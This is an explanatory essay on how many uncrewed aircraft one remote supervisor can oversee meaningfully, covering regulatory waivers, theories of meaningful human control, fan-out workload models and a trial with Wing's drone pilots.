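# When One Person Supervises Too Many Uncrewed Aircraft for Human Oversight to Be Meaningful

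## How one person supervises many uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft, commonly called a drone, flies without a pilot on board. Until recently, one person on the ground usually flew one such aircraft and kept it in sight. Delivery companies, police forces and air-taxi developers are now moving to having software fly the aircraft while one person in a control room watches over several, dozens or even a hundred of them. That person, called the remote supervisor here, is often also the remote pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight. As the number of aircraft grows, the supervisor may at some point no longer be able to notice a failure, understand it and act on it in time, which would make the responsibility only formal. The question is where that point lies and how an operator or a regulator could tell that a fleet has passed it.

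Trevor Wischnewsky supervises delivery drones in Dallas for Flytrex, which delivers food by hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, to addresses within three miles. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports that he supervises up to 10 drones at the busiest times. He monitors each delivery from the operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors, and intervenes when needed rather than flying the drones himself. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and he brought it back safely. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold a drone certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and complete a course of several weeks, so that they can take over an aircraft if necessary.

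### What the aircraft does and what reaches the ground

One person can watch 10 drones because the drones need little human input. At Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, individual flights require no human interaction. Mark Blanks wrote in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that the navigation system plans the routes, the aircraft fly them, and the system checks its own health, flags faults and responds to contingencies.

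Keeping the aircraft apart is also largely automatic. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) for the first time authorised several commercial drone operators to fly in the same airspace, with Wing and its competitor Zipline sharing data and planned flights through a common traffic-management service. In such a system, each aircraft reserves its route before launch, according to a Zipline fact sheet. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a company release, reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with those of other operators, which is already more than people could coordinate by voice. Crewed aircraft do not reserve routes in the drones' system, but many broadcast their position, and Wing told the Australian government that its American drones carry a receiver for these signals as a backup means of avoiding those aircraft.

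If something breaks, the first response is automatic too. Zipline's fixed-wing model carries a parachute, as the FAA (2026) noted in an environmental review.

The command link is a radio or network connection that carries data from the aircraft to the control room and commands back. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, which permits Wing to depart from the ordinary drone rules, requires the ground station to show altitude, position, direction, ground speed, battery condition, navigation signal quality, link strength and distance from the station in real time. The station must also sound or display an alert when performance degrades, an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the link drops or an intruder appears. Wing's supervisors watch symbols on a map, the weather, other traffic and the alerts, but have no joystick or live camera picture. They can still intervene. Zipline's *Introducing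 the future of remote operations for commercial drones* describes the typical intervention as a pilot overriding a flight path because of bad weather or an unexpected aircraft.

A supervisor on the ground gets limited information about a flight. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San José State University and NASA, told Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft is in turbulence or hail, and cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. The link can also fail. Under the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline's test sites, an aircraft that loses the link must follow a predetermined route to regain contact and, if that fails, carry out a lost-link procedure that the company described in its application. Bobby Healy, the founder of the delivery company Manna, said in The Infinite Loop's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026)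 that nothing that affects safety should depend on a connection to the ground, because "networks can never be reliable". An aircraft designed this way must be able to manage without a supervisor, at least for a while.

A partly working control link can be more dangerous than no link. Marchbank recounts the crash of an American military Global Hawk in North Dakota in August 2021, after its ground workstation locked up 14 hours into the flight. The aircraft was programmed to return to base by itself, but the pilot did not cut the link, and the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators found that it would have descended normally if the pilot had cut the link. The safe automated descent therefore depended on the pilot recognising what had happened and cutting the link.

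### From flying to managing exceptions

In manual control, each movement the person makes with the stick changes the aircraft's speed, height or direction. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, such as a destination or a route, monitors how the automation carries them out, and changes them when circumstances change. Under management by exception, the automation handles the routine goals as well, and the person acts only when something is wrong.

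A police pilot with several drones mostly does supervisory control. *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer Skydio, describes a pilot who is finishing one emergency call when another comes in. The pilot sends a second drone to the new call and leaves the first to fly home and land by itself. Wischnewsky and his counterparts at Wing work closer to management by exception. A customer's order starts the flight, and the supervisor acts only when an alert or a change in the weather calls for it.

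Inattention is harder to detect under management by exception than under manual control. A manual pilot who stops paying attention soon loses the aircraft, and everyone can see it. Under management by exception, a supervisor is right to take no action for nearly the whole shift, so an attentive supervisor and an inattentive one produce the same record until an exception occurs.

People in the industry often describe these arrangements by the human's relation to "the loop". Mitchell Bannink, chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, explained the usual scheme to Marchbank. A human in the loop makes the decisions at every stage of the flight, a human on the loop oversees a machine that acts without prior approval, and a human out of the loop hears about the flight after it is over. Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" differently, to describe someone who has been monitoring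 a system rather than controlling it and has lost track of what it is doing. A supervisor with an "on the loop" job can be out of the loop in this second sense, which is the one that matters for whether oversight works.

### Who decides and who answers

When software takes over the flying, some of the supervisor's power goes with it. Andy Lacher of NASA set out the vocabulary at a July 2025 meeting of regulators, companies and researchers who work on multi-aircraft operations. In Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), his definitions run as follows:

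- Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions.
- Responsibility is the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end.
- Accountability is the obligation to answer for what a responsible party did.

Lacher expects people to delegate more authority and responsibility to automation than they do today, when its powers are limited and a human can often revoke them. He does not think they can delegate accountability, because only a person or an organisation of people can explain their actions and bear the consequences. The regulators at the same meeting similarly said that, however automated the flight, the person who put the aircraft in the air and the business that operates it remain accountable.

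In Wischnewsky's gust incident, authority, responsibility and accountability were aligned. The automation had the authority to fly the departure, and he had the authority to end it and the responsibility to see the flight through safely. If the drone had come down on someone, he and Flytrex would have had to answer for it. If the gust had come while he was busy with another aircraft and unable to intervene, he would have been just as accountable, although he could have decided nothing. Lacher treats responsibility as closely tied to authority. High supervision ratios strain that tie, because a person can formally have full authority over 50 aircraft but have time to exercise it over only one.

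### How many aircraft per person

The supervision ratio is the number of aircraft in flight per remote supervisor, written 1:N. CASA's *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024), guidance from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, defines a one-to-many operation as one in which a single remote pilot in command centrally controls several aircraft, typically from one ground station and along predefined paths. "Controls" here ranges from steering the aircraft to waiting for an alarm. Published ratios also need careful reading because they may describe an ordinary working day, the maximum a regulator permits, or a simulator exercise.

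In current operations, one person usually supervises fairly few aircraft. At the July 2025 meeting, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that 1:4 (one person to four aircraft) was typical in Europe and that some operators reached 1:10 beyond line of sight. The limit there depends on the operator's risk assessment and the expected workload, including contingencies. New Zealand's regulator said the maximum there for agricultural spraying was 1:3. Wischnewsky's 10 drones over Dallas, which are in daily commercial service, are at the top of this range. American police forces are at the lower end. According to Skydio, the Las Vegas police received permission for 1:4 in September 2025, and 12 more agencies followed in 2026.

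Permissions go much higher. Wing's waiver, in force since September 2025, lets one remote pilot operate up to 100 drones. An earlier FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), for a shorter Wing campaign in May, set the limit at 50 and applied only in areas closed to outsiders. The waiver for 100 requires observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each aircraft and excludes paid cargo on flights beyond the pilot's sight, so it is not evidence that one person watches 100 customer deliveries over a city. Zipline comes closer to claiming that. In slides for a May meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, Zipline (2026) listed a 1:100 ratio among the approvals behind its urban and suburban service, but did not name the regulator or say how many aircraft its pilots actually supervise. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for other Zipline delivery flights allows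 six per pilot.

Unmanned Airspace's *Wing approved to expand drone deliveries in Melbourne* reported that Wing had received approval in Australia to fly 50 delivery drones per pilot, triple the earlier limit. Wing has since stopped delivering in the country, according to Australian Aviation's *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*.

The largest number comes from an approved light show, described by Hately, in which two pilots flew 600 aircraft, or 300 each, with four observers and a project manager. A light show is a single rehearsed performance at one site, and the pilots' main decision is whether to stop it. With 600 separate deliveries, each aircraft would be in a different situation.

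Passenger aircraft are at the other extreme, and supervising several at once is still being tested in the laboratory. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a four-seat air taxi with no cockpit, announced on 15 July that one supervisor had managed three aircraft in a simulation with NASA. The test linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Wisk's supervisors handled flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart, while air traffic controllers supplied by NASA used their existing tools and procedures. Paul Brinkmann reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the trial lasted four days and included emergencies, such as a missed approach followed by a landing elsewhere, and that a supervisor sometimes had more than one emergency to handle.

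The researchers recorded how quickly supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks took, how well supervisors understood the situation and how heavy the workload felt to them. These are sensible measures, but Wisk published none of the results and declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. Its statement that the trial proved the ratio safe is so far an unverified company claim about its own product.

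NASA's researchers have been more cautious. In January 2026 a team from its Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology presented work in which operators looked at displays for up to 10 vehicles. The team concluded that going from four to 10 "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new interface, Aerospace America reported. The finding is weaker than the limit of four that one consultant in the audience took it to be, because the 10-vehicle displays were static mock-ups and the finding rests on what operators said about them. A trial with Wing's pilots, also on the agenda of the July 2025 meeting, found no loss of performance as the number of drones grew. Michael Politowicz, a member of the Langley team, doubts that there is a single limit, because the number depends on what the operator has to do.

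The number of aircraft one person can supervise also depends on who else is available to help. At Langley, Politowicz and his colleagues plan for an operator to hand an aircraft with a problem to a colleague, who then supervises only that aircraft, a ratio of 1:1. Adding people does not always help, though. Hately told the meeting about operations in which a second operator had caused confusion because nobody had defined the roles well.

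### Meaningful and nominal oversight

Regulators have tended to reassure the public by pointing to the human pilot. CASA's *Drone delivery services* says that delivery companies "always have a licensed drone pilot at the helm". When Wing launched in Canberra, CASA went further and said that pilots "will know instantly" if a drone departs from its standard mission, as Australian Aviation's *Wing drone delivery service takes flight* reported. That is a factual claim about human attention and alarms, and it could be false for a given fleet even with a licensed pilot at every desk.

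As a working definition for testing such claims, oversight is meaningful when the person can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. It is nominal when the person has the duty to oversee but no realistic chance of changing the outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have developed fuller theories of human control, but even by this simple definition, oversight can't be judged by the number of aircraft per supervisor alone. The same supervisor of 10 drones may have meaningful oversight when a storm is 20 minutes away, but only nominal oversight when a rotor fails just above the rooftops.

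In an invented example, the illustrative fleet, a supervisor is on duty for 1,500 hours a year and always has 20 aircraft in flight during that time. An event needing a human occurs once in 5,000 flight hours. The supervisor therefore oversees 30,000 flight hours a year and can expect six events, or one in every 250 hours on duty. Even if each event took 10 minutes to deal with, the supervisor would spend only one hour a year on the events that justify the job, and the other 1,499 hours waiting for them.

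The average time between events depends on how many aircraft one person supervises. With one aircraft, the same supervisor would meet an event about once in three years and could give that aircraft full attention. With 100, an event would come every 50 hours, which is far better for staying in practice, but the supervisor would have to handle it while 99 other aircraft were in the air. These averages assume that events arrive independently. A squall line or a fault in the navigation signal would affect many of the 20 aircraft at once, and the year's six events could all happen in a single afternoon.

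## What makes human control meaningful

The working definition of meaningful oversight is based on what one person can notice, understand and change. Philosophers and lawyers have asked more broadly when a machine that acts by itself is still under human control. By some of their answers, a fleet can be under meaningful human control even if its supervisor controls nothing.

### From armed drones to civil systems

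The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and doing so could be legal. Article 36 replied that somebody sets the parameters of every mission, so if that counts as human control, the promise rules nothing out. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings and must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable for the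 outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that a person who merely presses a button on a computer's instruction does not have meaningful control.

In the 2013 paper, Article 36 also raised an early version of the worry about supervision ratios. It held that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration.

Veluwenkamp (2022) noted in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term has since spread to many other fields. Diplomats have meanwhile changed the wording. A group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

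### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives the fullest theory of such control. It starts from the ways a person can be present without being in control. The person may influence only the least important parts of the process, or may lack information or options. Someone with real influence may still be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Making such a person legally responsible does not give them the knowledge and opportunity they would need to be blamed fairly.

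Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a theory of moral responsibility to explain what is missing in these cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia breaks the first requirement, and brainwashing breaks the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the two requirements into conditions on the whole system of people and machines.

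They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however much software lies between the people and the effect. It has to represent the relevant facts correctly, and its behaviour has to change when those facts or reasons change. They test this by asking what the system would have done if things had been different, an approach they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without error. It did so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A delivery drone could fail in the same way if it had learned that short grass is safe to land on, because lawns were usually empty in its training images, and then chose a lawn where people were having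 a picnic. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if the drone has never had to deal with an occupied lawn.

The reasons a system must respond to can belong to designers, legislators or anyone else along the chain, not only the operator, and how reliably it must respond depends on the setting. Engineers can also achieve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a separate lane for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and reserved drone routes work the same way. Tracking does not make a system good, however. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

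The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody can fairly be held to account for the result, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

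The term "tracing" comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, though policies allow the pilot to override it in some cases. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand that the equipment will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame for a collision that nobody in the cockpit could have prevented by then. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace to the designers, who also have a duty to make such a check feasible.

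Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to fly the aircraft manually. Tracking concerns what the machine's behaviour depends on, and tracing concerns who understood and accepted that behaviour. A person can satisfy the tracing condition months before the flight and far from where it takes place.

### Control of the fleet without control by the supervisor

The illustrative fleet shows how one of the two conditions can be met without the other. A motor fails on one of the 20 aircraft while it is above a street. The software steers towards the emptiest ground within reach and opens a parachute. It tracked the most important reason, the safety of people on the ground, if it would have chosen a different spot had people been standing there. Engineers made that possible by designing the landing logic, as did a safety manager by approving only routes with enough open ground.

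The supervisor learned of the failure from an alert after the parachute had opened. Her training covered the screen and the emergency procedures but not how the software determines that ground is empty, and the company never made that information available to her. Even if she knows that people will blame her, she can't understand the system's limits, so its behaviour does not trace to her. It does trace to the safety manager if he knew how often the software classifies a crowd as empty ground and accepted that he would have to answer for it. In that case the fleet is under meaningful human control, but the supervisor has contributed nothing to that control. If the manager relied on her to catch bad landing choices while she assumed that the software made none, the behaviour traces to nobody.

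The supervisor could still be responsible because of an earlier choice. If she knew the alerts were unreliable and took on 20 aircraft anyway, she is like the pilot who skipped the check. If the company sets the number of aircraft per supervisor and she cannot refuse it, the choice was the company's.

### What the person needs

Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so it cannot show whether a particular supervisor is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. They equate the first three with moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person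 who also wants to do the job. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and treat both as matters of degree, so the overseer has to be effective enough for the setting.

Causal power is the ability to affect the risk. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A supervisor of 20 aircraft may have a command that sends any of them home, but that command is a pseudo-option for an aircraft that has lost a motor it needs to stay up.

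In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of real options matters to the person choosing. Each of 274 online volunteers watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble. The screen then showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups, whose ratings did not detectably differ from one another. Accuracy improved only in the single-action group, which had no alternatives to choose between, and Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required in such a case. Their volunteers were mostly not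 drone experts, watched one aircraft and risked nothing, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, a supervisor whose only command is "land now" is in much the same position as the single-action group.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it. It does not require perfect knowledge. With 20 aircraft, the supervisor needs this knowledge about the right one at the right moment, and she cannot tell from a weak-link alert whether to wait or recall the aircraft.

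Self-control here means the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give an example close to the remote supervisor's job. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight becomes ineffective. A lapse in attention during the illustrative fleet's long waits between events is due more to the job than to the supervisor's character.

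A supervisor can lack fitting intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to guard against unfairness can conflict with the duty to deliver the best candidates. A supervisor whose employer counts completed deliveries faces a similar conflict when the wind rises, since recalling 20 aircraft leaves 20 customers without their orders. Having to file a report after every override can also discourage people from overriding.

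*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these conditions with research on job design and recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and work that people find motivating. This makes employers partly responsible for supervisors' attention and motivation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into more specific conditions. The relevant information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. The person must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention must exist. These distinctions help to locate a fault. If an alert never reaches the screen, or the supervisor overlooks or misreads it, the result is a failure of knowledge, but each of these faults needs a different fix.

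Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who watches in real time from people who study patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and from people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A supervisor who reports that one aircraft type keeps drifting in crosswinds can prompt a redesign, which gives her some control over the fleet's future flights even if she had none over the flights that drifted.

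### Control in advance or control during the flight

The main philosophical dispute is whether that kind of control is enough. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), drawing on work by Boardman and Butcher, distinguishes meaningful control, which gives strategic guidance, from effective control, which concerns operations, and argues that a system needs both. Others think that one can largely substitute for the other.

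In the weapons debate, Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Peter Asaro insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Turkey was closer to Roorda's position in the UN talks. A United Nations transcript records its view that references to human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but think he trusts existing procedures too much, because a commander may follow every step without understanding what the weapon will do.

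The best argument for advance control is that some systems must act faster than a person can. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct. A person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance still has what the paper calls anticipatory control. Engineers and managers can control a drone in the same way by setting its routes, its wind limit and the conditions under which its parachute opens. They have time to think and data from thousands of flights, whereas a supervisor would have only seconds. On this view, requiring a human to be involved in those final seconds adds no safety and mainly provides someone to blame.

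But rules made in advance cover only what their makers foresaw. Baum and Laux themselves point out that, of the kinds of corrective oversight they distinguish, only real-time oversight can change a particular decision. Adjusting the wind limit tonight cannot help an aircraft that was in trouble this afternoon. They also set a condition on advance control that a careless operator could miss. Someone must be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise its limits; otherwise those limits are only design choices.

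Those who want someone able to intervene during the flight argue mainly from cases that no one foresaw. In the Global Hawk crash, the automatic return could have brought the aircraft down safely only if the pilot had cut the link to the frozen workstation. Defenders of advance control can answer that the software should have detected the frozen workstation. They are right about this failure in hindsight, but that gives little assurance that software will handle the next unforeseen one.

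They have a better answer in that same crash, where a pilot was present and had the command that would have saved the aircraft but did not use it. A right to intervene is only as useful as the person's chance of using it well, and that chance shrinks when several aircraft need help at once. Article 36's own warning about simultaneous attacks counts against relying on one supervisor for 20 aircraft. Asaro's case for a human decision is also somewhat weaker outside war, because it concerns the choice to kill, which requires moral judgement about a particular person. Most of what people want from a delivery drone, such as staying away from crowds and other aircraft, is easier to specify beforehand.

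Control exercised before the flight seems better suited to fast failures that engineers can foresee, and control during the flight to slower ones they did not foresee. If the company operating the aircraft relies on the supervisor to handle the second kind, it has to show that she can notice the problem, understand it, and act in time with a command that works. If she can't do all of these, her oversight of that event is nominal, however well other people designed the aircraft.

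## How much attention each aircraft gets as the fleet grows

A supervisor can find a problem that the software has missed only if she pays some attention to the right aircraft, and each aircraft added to the fleet leaves less attention for the others. In the early 2000s, researchers worked out a formula for how many ground robots one person could manage, and engineers have since applied it to drones. The formula gives sensible answers for machines that often need help, but its answers become absurd when help is rarely needed.

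### The fan-out model

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich consider a robot that a person instructs and then leaves alone. The robot makes good progress until it meets an obstacle or reaches the end of its instructions, and its performance then drops below an acceptable level. The time until that drop is the neglect time (NT). The interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to choose which robot to help, work out its situation, plan a remedy and enter the command.

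Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the person for IT of that. Its share of the person's time is IT / (NT + IT). The person can take on more robots until these shares add up to all of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call the resulting maximum the fan-out (FO):

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes before it needs a person, who then spends 30 seconds on it. The supervisor can attend to 20 other aircraft in those 10 minutes, so the fan-out is 21. This assumes that each aircraft needs her just as she becomes free, and it leaves her no spare time, which is too much to ask of anyone for long. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70 percent of the time. In this example,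 staying within that limit would mean supervising at most 14 aircraft.

Interaction time also grows with the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich note that finding the right robot takes longer when there are more to search through, and that a person who switches robots has to reorient herself to what the new one is doing. They suspect that this reorienting is the main limit on how many robots one person can manage, however capable the robots are. If it lengthened each interaction from 30 seconds to a minute, the fan-out would drop from 21 to 11.

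Most of an interaction is thinking, which can't be timed directly, so Olsen and Goodrich calculate the interaction effort instead. They give a person more robots than she can use, count how many keep working acceptably on average, and solve the equation for the effort. Olsen and Wood use a similar method in *Fan-out*, with an equation based on how long a robot stays active.

### Waiting for the supervisor

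In the original formula, help starts the moment an aircraft needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time (WT), which has two causes. The supervisor may be busy with another aircraft, so that a queue forms, or she may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Their version is:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds lowers the limit from 21 aircraft to 11, and an average wait of 90 seconds lowers it to six. A waiting aircraft takes up none of the supervisor's working time, so the formula no longer just divides up that time. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the aircraft performs poorly throughout it. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a person can handle.

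Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which one person supervised four highly automated military drones on a mission against air defences. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from lapses in situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Even under management by exception, where queues should be short, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent. More automation may not solve this, because they note that awareness can also decline when the operator has too little to do.

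### A limit of 60,000 aircraft

Suppose an event in the illustrative fleet needs a human once in 5,000 flight hours, and the supervisor takes five minutes to deal with it. Five thousand hours are 300,000 minutes, so the original formula gives a fan-out of about 60,000 aircraft. The number remains unrealistically high after accounting for waiting time. A 67 percent cut still leaves about 20,000 aircraft, and an average wait of an hour leaves more than 4,600.

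Part of the problem is that neglect time no longer indicates how long a person can look away, as it roughly does for a ground robot that stops every few minutes. The 5,000 hours are an average over many thousands of short flights, so the next failure may come a minute from now. The formula also treats delay as lost productivity, which suits a robot that has stopped at a rock and can wait an hour, but not a drone that is losing height over a street.

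Average workload also doesn't show how long events wait for attention. Sixty thousand aircraft would produce 12 events an hour, which at five minutes each would fill the supervisor's hour exactly. Because real events come in clumps, the queue would keep growing. Even with 42,000 aircraft, when the supervisor would be busy 70 percent of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly six minutes if events arrive at random. Simultaneous events are harder to understand as well as slower to clear. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed students recordings of simulated missions on an early version of their display, and 83 percent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

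With 20 aircraft, events almost never have to wait in a queue. The supervisor spends five minutes on an event every 250 hours, so if events are independent, the chance that she is busy with one when another occurs is about 1 in 3,000. Nearly all the waiting would then come from her failure to notice an event, and because the formula cannot predict how long that lasts, someone has to measure it and enter it as an input.

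The basic model sets no useful limit because it counts requests for help and assumes that the supervisor notices every one. It also assumes that the aircraft sends a request whenever it should. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often saw that a robot was heading into a dead end before its software detected a problem, because the software measured progress by whether the robot was getting closer to its target. A drone that has miscalculated its position could likewise report a normal flight, and the supervisor would find the error only by checking on it.

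### Three seconds a minute

If a supervisor divided her time equally among 20 aircraft, each would get three seconds a minute. With 100 aircraft, each would get six-tenths of a second. The real figures would be lower, because she also needs time to check the weather and other traffic, and she will sometimes glance away from the screen. If she looked at each of the 20 aircraft in turn for three seconds, a fault that began just after she looked would go unseen for 57 seconds. With 100 aircraft at the same pace, it would go unseen for almost five minutes. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security guard whose monitor steps through a building's cameras in this way, giving each equal time, so that a fast intruder is likely to get past.

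With alerts, the supervisor can go straight to the aircraft that needs attention instead of checking each one in turn. But alerts work only as well as the rule that triggers them. Olsen and Goodrich note that in a windstorm, a system that picks the camera with the most movement would keep showing a security guard waving trees, and could be worse than showing each camera in turn. The supervisor also has to work out why the system picked a particular aircraft, which may lengthen the interaction.

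Three seconds a minute per aircraft is therefore a fair measure of how much supervisors can contribute when the alerts miss something, though it describes their usual work poorly.

### The trial with Wing's pilots

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to working drone pilots when the fleet more than doubles. The Oregon State University team used Wing's own delivery display and flight simulator to simulate deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. One screen showed the drones and a weather report, and the other showed crewed aircraft in the area and a chat channel. Seven Wing pilots took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings.

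The remaining six pilots each completed two 60-minute sessions on the same day. In the first, three supervised drones from 10 launch sites, with an average of about 27 in flight, and the other three supervised drones from 24 sites, with an average of about 31 in flight. In the second, all six supervised drones from 24 sites, with an average of about 76 in flight.

Each hour had six 10-minute blocks. Three quiet blocks alternated with a block in which one crewed aircraft came near, a block in which two did, and finally a block in which the weather report worsened. Pilots had to watch the crewed aircraft closely, but the researchers designed the encounters so that nobody would need to stop deliveries. When the weather report worsened, however, pilots were supposed to pause all further departures.

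An algorithm estimated workload from 0 to 100 using sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and forearm muscle activity. The researchers classed scores below 20 as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. To test situation awareness, they asked pilots in every block which crewed aircraft they considered most erratic, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether they expected its operability to change in the next two minutes.

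| | 10 sites, smaller fleet | 24 sites, smaller fleet | 24 sites, larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average aircraft in flight | 27.3 | 30.7 | 76.3 |
| Average measured workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct awareness answers | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Gaze at the drone display, per aircraft per hour | 26 seconds | 21 seconds | 8 seconds |

Average workload was almost the same in all three conditions and never came near overload. A single crewed aircraft raised it slightly, by a similar amount regardless of fleet size. The pilots rated their own workload lowest with the larger fleet.

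The last row of the table is derived from the eye-tracking records. Pilots looked at the drone display for roughly 10 to 12 minutes of each hour, whether it showed 27 aircraft or 76, so the average attention per aircraft fell by about two-thirds. With the larger fleet, 60 percent of the recorded gaze went to the display of crewed traffic. The pilots were evidently watching the airspace for threats to the fleet as a whole instead of checking 76 drones one by one. That is a reasonable way to work if each drone can operate safely on its own.

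### A workload model that rises slowly

Adams and colleagues had predicted that fleet size would matter little, and they adapted a standard modelling program to reflect this. The program, IMPRINT Pro, normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra aircraft, so that 76 aircraft are 76 times as much work as one. The team replaced this with a logarithmic formula:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n aircraft, a is the workload of monitoring one, ln is the natural logarithm, and r determines how fast workload grows. The team reasoned that people scan a crowded display more efficiently than one item at a time, so each additional aircraft adds less work than the one before. They set r at 0.5 based on their earlier research on drone swarms and multi-drone pilots. With that value, each doubling of the fleet adds about a third of the workload of monitoring one aircraft.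 Monitoring 27 aircraft is 2.6 times the work of monitoring one, and monitoring 76 is 3.2 times.

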